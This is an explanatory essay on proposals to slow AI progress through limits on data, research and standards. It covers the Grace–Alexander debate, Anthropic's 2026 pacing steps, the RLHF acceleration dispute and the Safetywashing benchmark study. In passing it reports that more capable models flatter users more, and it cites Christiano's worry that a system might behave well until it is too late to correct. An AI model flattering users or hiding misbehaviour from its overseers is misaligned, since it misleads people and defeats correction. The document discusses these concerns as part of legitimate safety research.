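# Slowing AI progress through limits on training data, research and standards, and the objections

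## What slowing AI means and where the proposals came from

Slowing AI progress means lowering the rate at which AI systems become more capable. Since 2022 a growing number of people have proposed doing this deliberately. Most of them believe that systems much more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend. Alignment research, which works on that problem, is part of safety research, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Capabilities research makes systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The basic case for a slowdown is that extra time is worth having if capabilities research would otherwise yield a dangerous system before safety research has found out how to control it.

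Some proposals would limit the data that developers may train on, and some would limit research. Others would impose standards, which are written requirements for how developers build, test or document a system. Each of these is a lever, meaning a rule or practice that could change the pace of AI development.

### Computing power, data and algorithms

A modern AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. Computing power, or "compute", limits how many adjustments the developer can make and how many parameters the model can have. Data is what the model learns from, including web pages, books, code, images and text produced by other models. Algorithms are the methods, such as the model's design,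 the training procedure and the way the developer filters the data.

These inputs partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm lets the same chips yield a better model, which researchers call algorithmic progress. "Effective compute" is computing power multiplied by the gain from that progress. If a company doubles its computing power and finds methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. If its computing power were frozen, the new methods would still triple its effective compute. Gains in other inputs can likewise partly offset a restriction on any single one.

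Better algorithms used to come from human researchers alone, but AI has begun to contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, as an input to AI research alongside data, human labour and compute. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. But a company can now buy some of its research effort as compute, so compute and algorithms are harder to separate than they were in 2022.

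A data-ownership rule, for example, limits training data by letting people refuse, charge for or withdraw permission to use their text, images or personal data. Research limits slow improvements in algorithms, either because fewer people look for better methods or because new methods spread more slowly.

Standards apply later, after a model is trained, and can restrict either its use or the next training run. A test that a developer must pass before training a more capable model delays capability directly, while a test required before selling a model delays revenue and holds up the next model only indirectly. None of these measures restricts compute directly, although many proposals do, partly because only a few manufacturers make the chips and governments can monitor large data centres.

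### Three meanings of slowing

People who argue about slowing AI often mean different things by it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists three meanings in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She uses the phrase "slowing down dangerous AI", which is narrower than slowing AI.

In the simplest sense, slowing AI means lowering the general pace of progress, as would happen if funding for AI declined. It can also mean shifting effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes. For example, if researchers became widely worried about very large models, people and money might move to other projects, and the total amount of AI research could stay the same. Her third meaning is halting some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. She adds that the halt might be permanent for systems that are intrinsically unsafe.

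These approaches affect safety research differently. A general fall in funding can also take money from safety teams, and if safety research slows as much as capabilities research, the additional years are much less useful, though they may still give legislators and the public time to react. Shifting effort away from risky work avoids this, provided someone can identify which work is risky. The usefulness of a halt depends almost entirely on the test for resuming and who administers it.

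Grace's definition is deliberately broad. It includes measures whose supporters don't care about slowing AI and only want proof of safety before a particular development, because requiring that proof implies slower progress anyway. One could object that this makes "slowing AI" too easy to agree with, since hardly anybody would defend building a system known to be catastrophic. The disagreement is then about the burden of proof, meaning whether a developer must show that a system is safe before continuing or a critic must show that it is dangerous before anyone stops.

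Limits on training data mostly slow AI development as a whole, because large language models need large amounts of text whatever their purpose. Limits on research could in principle target particular kinds of work. Safety standards come closest to a conditional halt, but only if failing the test actually stops the work.

### A delay and a lower rate

Strictly speaking, a slowdown is a lower rate of progress. A pause stops some kind of work for a time, after which it may resume at the old speed. Suppose capability rises by 12 points a year on some index and the level people worry about is 36 points away, or three years at the current speed.

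- Stop all work for six months, then resume at 12 points a year: 0.5 + 36/12 = 3.5 years.
- Keep working, but at 8 points a year: 36/8 = 4.5 years.

The gap widens when the level is further away. For a level 72 points away, the six-month stop still adds six months, while the lower rate adds three years. The lower rate also lengthens every stage on the way. The last six points before the worrying level take nine months instead of six, which matters if safety researchers have the most to learn then. A one-off delay can also shrink afterwards if developers catch up using chips and ideas that accumulated during the stop (an "overhang").

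Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models, and it adopted measures of both sorts in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation and described steps the company had taken alone. One was to put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This one-off delay moved pretraining from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The same newspaper reports a trial rule under which Anthropic waits 14 days after training each new model before using it for capabilities research on the next. For legislation, Amodei has suggested a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As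 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A wait that recurs with every model lowers the rate of progress. As a rough estimate, if a new generation takes 180 days and all work stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would lower the rate by about 7%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lower it by a quarter to a third. These are upper bounds for a cycle of that length, because human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

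Amodei calls an outright stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than he does. Common Dreams also reports that they have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The bill would impose the halt Grace proposes, but without its condition.

A legal limit on the rate of progress would also need a way to measure that rate. Thezvi's *AI #197* mentions OpenAI's suggestion to track the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. It is a single number that developers can compute easily, but it is much less clear whether it tracks the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into computer systems.

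### From a Twitter thread to a policy debate

In 2022, few people concerned about AI risk were working on ways to slow AI down. Grace's impression was that her colleagues accepted the advice not to speed it up but mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it.

One of the louder exceptions was Kerry Vaughan, formerly active in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In a Twitter thread that year, he said that laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind were causing the problem that safety researchers were trying to solve. These companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Vaughan thought that alignment could probably be solved with enough time and enough capable people, but that time was scarce and the laboratories' work was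 using it up.

Vaughan expected the reply that sensible executives would decline to release a dangerous system. He answered that the damage happens earlier. Each paper a laboratory publishes, each researcher it trains and each product it sells makes it easier for other laboratories to build the same thing, so restraint at the last step helps only if the laboratory can also stop everyone else. This seems right, but it assumes that safety research advances at the same speed whatever happens in capabilities research, which many people at the laboratories would deny. Vaughan also accused the builders of recklessness, which presupposes that they understood the danger. Some participants in the discussion that followed doubted that anyone had made the case for that danger clearly enough.

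The thread contained a demand that the laboratories stop, but no policy for making them do so. A writer using the pseudonym "Norman Borlaug", after the famous agronomist, proposed deliberately overregulating AI in a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed AI risk for years. The writer argued that modern states are very good at imposing burdensome rules, even against their own interests, and that a rule can slow an industry whether or not it makes sense. The post's examples included American zoning law and military procurement.

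Borlaug wanted lobbyists to persuade the US Congress to create a committee on "AI bias and public welfare" that would have to approve every new state-of-the-art model before deployment. Universities would put academic AI publications through an onerous ethics review and add requirements after each embarrassment. A publicity campaign about job losses and biased systems would create political pressure. The plan combined a licensing scheme with a limit on research, and its stated grounds would have differed from Borlaug's real motive, fear of extinction.

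Much of the criticism on the forum concerned this last feature. Critics argued that a group known for supporting rules on pretexts loses the trust it needs when it wants to say something true, and that it can't control what a committee set up on those pretexts does next. Another reader questioned Borlaug's example of Germany, which shut down nuclear plants and burned coal instead. The rules there had suppressed one way of generating electricity in favor of a more harmful one, whose harms were less visible to the rule-makers, and badly aimed AI rules could do something similar.

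About a year later Borlaug backed away from the crude version, explaining that it dated from a time of strong feeling and less careful thought. Borlaug now suggested requiring new systems to pass a set of safety benchmarks and reach a reasonable level of interpretability, meaning that people could tell from a model's internal workings why it behaves as it does. Eventually, a hard cap would also limit the compute in any training run, and the cap would fall over time to offset algorithmic improvements. Developers could meet the interpretability and safety requirements by making safer systems, whereas the original committee was useful only insofar as it obstructed development. How much the new version would slow developers down depends on the level of interpretability it requires. If that level is beyond what researchers can achieve, the standard works as a halt.

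The blogger Scott Alexander discussed slowing AI in August 2022 in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an Astral Codex Ten essay also titled "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He said this was the question readers most often asked him about AI safety. He opposed a hostile campaign against AI companies, mainly because he thought it would hurt the ones most willing to listen, but he listed several gentler options. Governments might regulate so heavily that all research slows, or allow only three big companies to research AGI, on condition that they do it very slowly and carefully. Rules on data ownership, an issue privacy advocates were already raising, could also slow AI research without attacking the companies.

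Alexander's list also includes standards, but he thought government-backed safety standards might speed up the deployment of safe and useful AI products. He compared them to the shared specifications for wifi and cryptography. Limits on training data and a version of the limits on research appear in his text, but the idea of using standards to slow AI comes from elsewhere, including Borlaug's revision.

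Grace replied in December 2022 to Alexander and to a longer list of objections she had collected in conversation. She said she had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was a good idea. She complained that people who would gladly spend their careers on aligning a superhuman machine rejected coordination among a number of humans as too hard. She also thought they pictured sabotage or world government, when there were more boring options. Laboratories could publish less. Researchers could agree in advance on precautions for specific situations, as biologists did for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference, and governments could reduce the supply of compute through regulation and trade policy.

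Grace answered those who thought restraint futile with a list of valuable technologies that had advanced far more slowly than they could have. By her account, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, and they did not need an explicit agreement to avoid it. Technologies can also develop slowly without any restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

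The list is good evidence against the claim that people always build a valuable technology as fast as they can, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Penicillin was neglected, and no one can choose to neglect a technology that already has the world's attention. Human cloning shows that rivals can hold back without a treaty, but the reward for breaking ranks was small because cloning a person was never likely to earn a company much in the short term.

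When Alexander wrote, OpenAI had released GPT-3 and DALL-E but not ChatGPT. Four years later, Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year. On 20 November, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

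## Scott Alexander's account of why safety researchers do not oppose AI companies

In an essay published on Astral Codex Ten on 8 August 2022, Alexander tried to explain why people who thought AI might end the world were on friendly terms with the people building it. He began by imagining the energy industry arranged the same way. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

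Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AI safety research and AI companies were already closely connected. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest capabilities companies of 2022, also had two of the largest safety teams. Some laboratories did work that could count as either safety or capabilities research, since the two overlap technically.

Alexander supposed that AI companies saw nothing strange in employing safety researchers, since building aircraft and keeping them from crashing are jobs that go together. But many safety researchers wanted to delay superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until somebody had learned to align it. That made it strange for them to work for the companies developing AI.

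Scott Alexander considered whether AI safety researchers should behave more like environmental activists. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would make the movement lose all its support at once. That left social disapproval and lobbying. Someone whose friend took a job in capabilities research could show mild disapproval instead of admiring the project. Lobbyists could ask for regulation because they trusted the government to regulate wisely, or because they expected clumsy rules to hold back the industry, as he thought rules had done to nuclear power in the United States and genetically modified crops in Europe. He cited earlier calls for more of this, including Borlaug's *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*. Most people in AI safety were doing none of it, and he set out to explain why.

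### How safety advocates came to found the companies

Alexander began by arguing that the safety movement had helped create the companies it was supposed to oppose. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was a very early proponent of AI safety who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had said that as superintelligence came closer, the best thing might be to stop improving the systems and have the world's best mathematicians study them in detail. Alexander guessed that DeepMind had hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leaders, who could then take their time checking everything without a rival close behind.

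If that was the plan, OpenAI spoiled it. The press introduced OpenAI as Elon Musk's company for making sure that AI does not destroy the world, but its founding probably started a race against DeepMind. Alexander admitted that he didn't fully understand its founders' thinking. He considered a defence based on the threat of asteroids but found it weak, because the philosopher Toby Ord had put the risk of an extinction-level impact at 0.0001% per century and the risk of extinction from building AI too fast at 10%. He allowed that the defence might be stronger if it were based on engineered plagues or nuclear war instead.

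Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious. Anthropic raised $580 million, most of it, according to Alexander, from effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong) who believed that claim. Well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already started building the technology it warned about. Alexander thought that if it hadn't, it probably would eventually.

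A campaign against these companies would therefore have targeted the movement's own friends and investments. This explains much of the reluctance to oppose them, but it doesn't show that the reluctance was wise.

### Race, coordination and friendship

Grace later summarized the essay's other points as the fear of losing a race, the difficulty of coordination, and the value of friendship with capabilities researchers.

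Alexander's argument about a race starts from the claim that shaming works only on companies that are susceptible to it. In 2022 he thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044, and later added China in 2048. The later dates allow more years of alignment research, but he expected OpenAI to apply whatever half-finished methods existed by 2040, even at some expense, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander said he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of research might persuade even the sceptics.

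A government could avoid this problem by slowing everyone under its authority at once. Alexander imagined a coalition of algorithmic fairness advocates, conservatives hostile to technology, trade unions and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. The largest AI companies might even support heavy rules, because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists that small competitors can't. But American rules do not bind China, and he thought a treaty with China sounded really hard. When he said so to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

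One reason Alexander gave was that safety researchers and AI companies were on friendly terms, which he described as an alliance that the researchers could either keep or betray. The companies employed safety teams that did good work, paid them well and gave them access to the latest models. A hostile movement might lose all of that. It would also find recruiting harder. Most of the students, academics and open-source programmers who might someday work on safety liked AI research and were neutral or mildly positive about safety. If the movement tried to prevent AI research, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

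Cooperation also offered hope of partial agreements. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get the companies to adopt a common policy on publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were hearing them out. Hassabis sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down near superintelligence, and other friendly companies might then join him. Alexander called the argument for betraying the alliance "pretty slim", since betrayal would damage the nearest companies most and lose all these advantages.

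Alexander had no alternative plan. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said that somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

### An explanation that readers took for a verdict

Many readers thought Alexander was defending a practice when he was explaining it. In September 2022, three months before Grace published her own long essay, the podcaster Michaël Trazzi released an interview with her and presented part of it as a rebuttal of Alexander's essay. Alexander replied that he was not sure she was actually against him, because he had meant to give an overview of different opinions more than a strong defence of one side. An archive page titled *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* preserves this remark and a more exasperated one from March 2023, by which time people were citing him as an authority against slowing AI. He asked them to stop and said he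 was not against it. He explained that every few weeks someone would write an essay demanding a slowdown with no specifics, everyone would agree, and nothing would happen, and he had wanted to get the discussion past that stage.

Alexander argued against a hostile campaign against AI companies, but he was willing to accept heavy regulation even though it offended his libertarian instincts. He was misunderstood as supporting an alliance with the companies because he gave several paragraphs to the case for it and only two sentences to the case against. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases him as arguing in a later essay that safety rules would add at most 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. Rules that cheap would hardly slow anyone down, so supporting them is compatible with almost any view about how fast AI should advance.

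### Whether asking for caution is a betrayal

In game theory, defecting means gaining at a cooperating partner's expense. Grace thought the word did not fit people who ask for slower progress. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI might do so, so someone who presses for caution is pursuing a goal the researchers share.

She also denied that AI researchers have any moral right to endanger everyone else, so asking them to be cautious doesn't deprive them of anything they are entitled to. She thought the supposed cooperation was lopsided, because safety people kept quiet about what they really wanted while capabilities people went ahead and built dangerous systems. If the worry is that the companies would retaliate, she wrote, people should call it a fear of punishment rather than betrayal. She thought that talk of betrayal could itself do harm. If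 someone describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner, the partner may start to feel hurt by something innocent.

Part of Grace's evidence was her 2022 survey of researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction, and about half were more pessimistic than Grace, whose own figure was around 7%. She recalled that only about 15% of the people she contacted responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. The share who gave the alignment problem the top rating for importance had risen from 5% to 20%, but only 8% gave the top rating to the value of working on it at the time. These researchers would probably have listened politely to a case for caution, but it is less clear that they would have agreed to slow their own work.

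Grace seems to be right on the moral question, since nobody owes a company silence about a danger it is creating. But Alexander's argument loses little when restated in her terms, because lost access, lost recruits and failed agreements are all punishments. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected severe ones. He thought that an attempt to slow research through regulation would fail, because politicians and voters like science, jobs and cures for diseases, and that AI researchers would then see safety people as enemies and Luddites. The remaining disagreement is about how AI researchers would react, an empirical question on which neither side had much evidence in 2022.

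Grace also gave an answer that doesn't depend on how the companies would react. She said that people who discuss slowing AI often ask what "we" should do, usually meaning the safety movement or the United States. Even if the safety movement could not risk offending the companies, most people don't belong to the movement, so they would not be betraying an alliance by opposing the companies.

Some outsiders have since protested. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a rally against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on a Saturday in March, and suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the safety field to get what it wants. A broader base would let safety researchers keep their jobs and their access while other people protested. This works only as long as company executives can tell the two groups apart, and they may not make much effort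 to do so if both groups ask for the same law.

### A shared goal

Grace's group, AI Impacts, published a reply to Alexander called *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, after a phrase in his essay. The reply attributes the friendship between safety and capabilities researchers to shared beliefs rather than strategy. Both groups believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for getting there. They mainly disagree about how hard AGI will be to align.

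People outside this community can reasonably reject every part of that belief. They may doubt that humanity should have long-term goals, or that the goals should be utopian. They may think that the obstacles are mostly social, or that it would be better to work on disease or energy shortages directly than to build an AGI to solve them.

The reply extends Alexander's comparison to three kinds of environmentalist. Degrowth environmentalists want less economic activity and do not think society should have abundant energy (a commenter who knew the degrowth literature objected to this description). Alternative energy environmentalists want plenty of energy, but from other sources such as sunlight or nuclear fission. Clean fossil fuel environmentalists expect people to go on burning coal, oil and gas, and they work on scrubbers, safer pipelines and carbon capture. Only this last group would feel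 at home at Alexander's imaginary party, and it would not be very surprising if one of them went from pipeline safety to founding a fracking company. The reply likens AI safety researchers to this group. It also expresses a wish for more people like the alternative energy environmentalists, who would work towards a better long-term future and refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable.

This fits the history of DeepMind and Anthropic well. If their founders wanted AGI from the beginning and differed from other enthusiasts mostly in how much they worried, the alliance could have formed without anyone calculating its value. This is also a reason to be a little suspicious of the strategic arguments for the alliance, since people can usually think of good reasons to stay allied with their friends.

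However, people who share a goal can evidently still fall out over how to reach it safely. The reply cites "Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far from Sufficient", a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk. Bensinger thus seems to share the utopian goal and the belief that AI is needed for it. Yet he has since become a harsh critic of the companies, and of the effective altruists who provided early money and talent for two of them, because he disagrees with them about how hard alignment is and who has to prove that a system is safe.

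### What the alliance had yielded by 2026

The best evidence that staying friendly with AI companies has worked is probably "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. If Exxon's engineers had signed a letter about the pace of oil extraction and Exxon had endorsed it, climate activists would have counted it as a great success.

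Alexander made a broader case for the alliance in a later exchange with Bensinger on X. He argued that if safety-minded people had stayed out of the companies, Anthropic would not exist, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing one another without any serious alignment teams. No head of a leading laboratory would be begging policymakers to wake up, and much less computing power would go to alignment research. The world would have gained a couple of years, which he considered pointless. He cared about how aware people were when the danger arrived, and he expected a delay to hold back that awareness as much as the danger. This assumes that people learn about AI risk almost entirely by watching AI get better, but Alexander himself was worried long before the systems were impressive.

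The letter also supports Grace. More than 1,100 people inside the industry signed it, and it would be odd to call a request for a slower pace a betrayal of them. It is weaker evidence about 2022, because four years of progress had since given employees more to worry about, and a request from colleagues is easier to accept than one from outside critics. The alliance may have persuaded them, or the technology alone may have done so.

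The speed of the companies weighs against this. Three of the four developers in Amar Ujala's count of new models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now own or are the laboratories that Alexander thought most open to persuasion, and releases continued in the months after the July letter. Anthropic's trial 14-day wait is a real but small concession.

In 2022 Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown. Amodei looks like a partial test of this. In the exchange on X, Alexander quoted him as saying that he wished there were another five to ten years before AGI, but that geopolitical adversaries made it impossible to slow down. If he meant it, one of the most important people to convince had accepted the argument for caution, but kept going because he feared losing a race. Friendly relations with a company can therefore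 restrain it only as far as the company thinks it can slow down without falling behind.

It is unclear whether the companies would have moved more slowly without their friends in the safety movement. Other firms might have hired the same engineers and done the same work. Bensinger said that this usually makes him sceptical of blaming anyone for the AI race, but he thought effective altruists had such an unusual combination of traits and views that nobody would simply have replaced them. Alexander replied that MIRI had itself introduced DeepMind to its funders and drawn Altman and Musk into AI. Both were comparing what happened with what might have happened, and it's hard to see what evidence could settle the disagreement.

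In the same exchange, Alexander said he increasingly felt like a chump for cooperating while Bensinger's side defected, this time against other safety advocates. He supported the campaign for a pause in theory, but he feared that its leaders would use any help he gave them to attack people working on other approaches. Another participant doubted that MIRI had any such strategy and thought its members were just angry and mistaken about what others believed. Alexander had worried in 2022 that a campaign for a slowdown would alienate safety researchers' friends at the companies, and by the time of this exchange it was also alienating their friends in the safety movement.

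## Whether safety research can be separated from capabilities research

Safety and capabilities researchers share employers, friends and methods. Some proposed research bans would slow capabilities research but spare safety research, so someone would have to decide which category each project belongs to. One of the hardest cases to classify is a training method that alignment researchers developed and that later helped turn language models into products.

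### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After pretraining, a language model can only continue text. If someone types a question about a leaking tap, the model may produce three more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce answers people prefer.

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
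2. The model produces several answers to each new prompt, and people mark which one they like better.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.
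4. The first model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1, since optimising the score alone tends to yield strange text that the reward model overrates.

People therefore need to judge only a small share of the answers, and the reward model grades the rest.

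Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research. Nobody can write down what people want as a formula, so he thought the simplest plausible strategy was to have people evaluate an AI's actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected the basic version to fail eventually, because people can't foresee the consequences of complicated actions and because a system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He hoped to fix this with more elaborate methods, such as having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that even basic training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

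The same training that makes a model better aligned, at least in the modest sense that it does what people ask, also makes it easier to sell. Customers want a civil answer to the question they asked, with nothing that would embarrass their employer, and human raters reward these qualities.

### How much RLHF sped up AI

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Critics had said that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He answered that others would soon have done the same work, and that training models only to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected safety research as a whole to add little to total progress, because few people do it, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before. He also thought avoiding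 RLHF would lead to faster progress later, which is a claim about the value of delay in general.

One reader objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano replied that the comparisons he had seen between two earlier OpenAI models, one with only supervised training and one with RLHF, showed modest differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, and because it surprised people who hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

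Christiano and the reader disagreed less once they gave numerical estimates. The reader guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 to 500 billion, and Christiano was willing to believe that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5%. He estimated that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The reader estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought AGI closer by a few days.

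Nobody measured any of this. The reader's best evidence was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If the guess was right, Sydney's failure would suggest that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF.

Christiano and the reader also disagreed about who would otherwise have developed RLHF. Christiano named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT. The reader replied that Schulman had safety motives too, and that the only other capabilities laboratory to have set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

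If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the work also had less benefit, because it gave safety researchers the method only a little earlier. Christiano conceded a similar point. The follow-up methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so safety researchers could have worked on other things until somebody else developed RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the work.

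Writers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, attacked his defence more broadly in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. They argued that an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years, because few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning and, before ChatGPT, the market put little pressure on them. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. They said a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique a few years before it spread, and laboratories trained models to use it only afterwards. This example counts against assuming that somebody always picks up a useful idea quickly, though it doesn't show that RLHF would have been delayed as long.

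They also claimed that small gains compound. They drew capability as an exponential curve and argued that a slight early push could bring catastrophe much closer. Commenters replied that the time saved by an early push doesn't grow on an exponential curve. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 5% brings every later level forward by about 26 days, whether the dangerous level is three years away or thirty. One commenter suggested that the claim might hold for hyperbolic growth, in which progress speeds up as capability rises. In the simplest version of that model, a 5% gain removes about 5% of the time remaining, which is nearly a year if 20 years remain and about five weeks if two years remain. Small early contributions are therefore much more worrying if AI progress speeds up further progress, which seems more plausible now that coding agents do some of the research.

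The Conjecture writers wanted a higher standard of proof for any safety project that advances capabilities. Such work brings money, publications and prestige, so people easily find reasons to do it, and any group can go ahead without asking the others. A commenter who had done alignment research at DeepMind and in academia described nearly the opposite experience, in which people in their circles gained status by working on safety and felt uncomfortable about contributing to capabilities at all.

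That discomfort has led some critics to complain that fear of speeding up AI keeps researchers from doing useful safety work. These researchers turn down jobs at leading laboratories, which then hire people who care less about the risk. They keep results to themselves, so other safety researchers learn less. A few even worry about interpretability, because understanding how a model works can help someone build a better one. The critics suspect that fear distorts judgment, making a vague harm ("this paper might shorten timelines") feel more real than an equally vague benefit.

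Some critics of caution about capabilities conclude that safety researchers should stop considering how their work affects timelines. That goes too far, since a project can advance capabilities a lot while improving safety very little, and researchers who ignore timelines won't notice. But the critics seem right to object to blanket caution. A researcher who refuses to work on anything that might make AI more useful could not have worked on RLHF, or on many of the experiments that came after it.

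### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of passing off capability gains as safety progress, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard tests of supposedly safe behaviour) simply because they are more capable.

Ren and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This sum, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, is a model's capabilities score. They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then computed the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities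 score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
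| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the top four rows seem to measure much the same thing as capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found this for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. The result in the bottom row is almost automatic, because a more capable model knows more about everything and knowing less counts as being safer on WMDP. The sycophancy figure is more informative. More capable models flattered their users more, so scaling alone would not fix the problem.

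Whether research counts as safety or capabilities work can depend on the metric used. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a language benchmark. Root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. A regulator using the Brier score would classify calibration research as capabilities work, but one using root mean square calibration error would classify it as safety work.

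This happens partly because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and accuracy varies widely between models. If a researcher applies two calibration methods to the same model, the Brier score may be a fair way to compare them. Anyone judging a research project should therefore ask how it changes a fixed model, which a correlation across models cannot show. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, because researchers have ignored such norms before. Once a metric is popular, people are tempted to improve their scores by building a more capable model.

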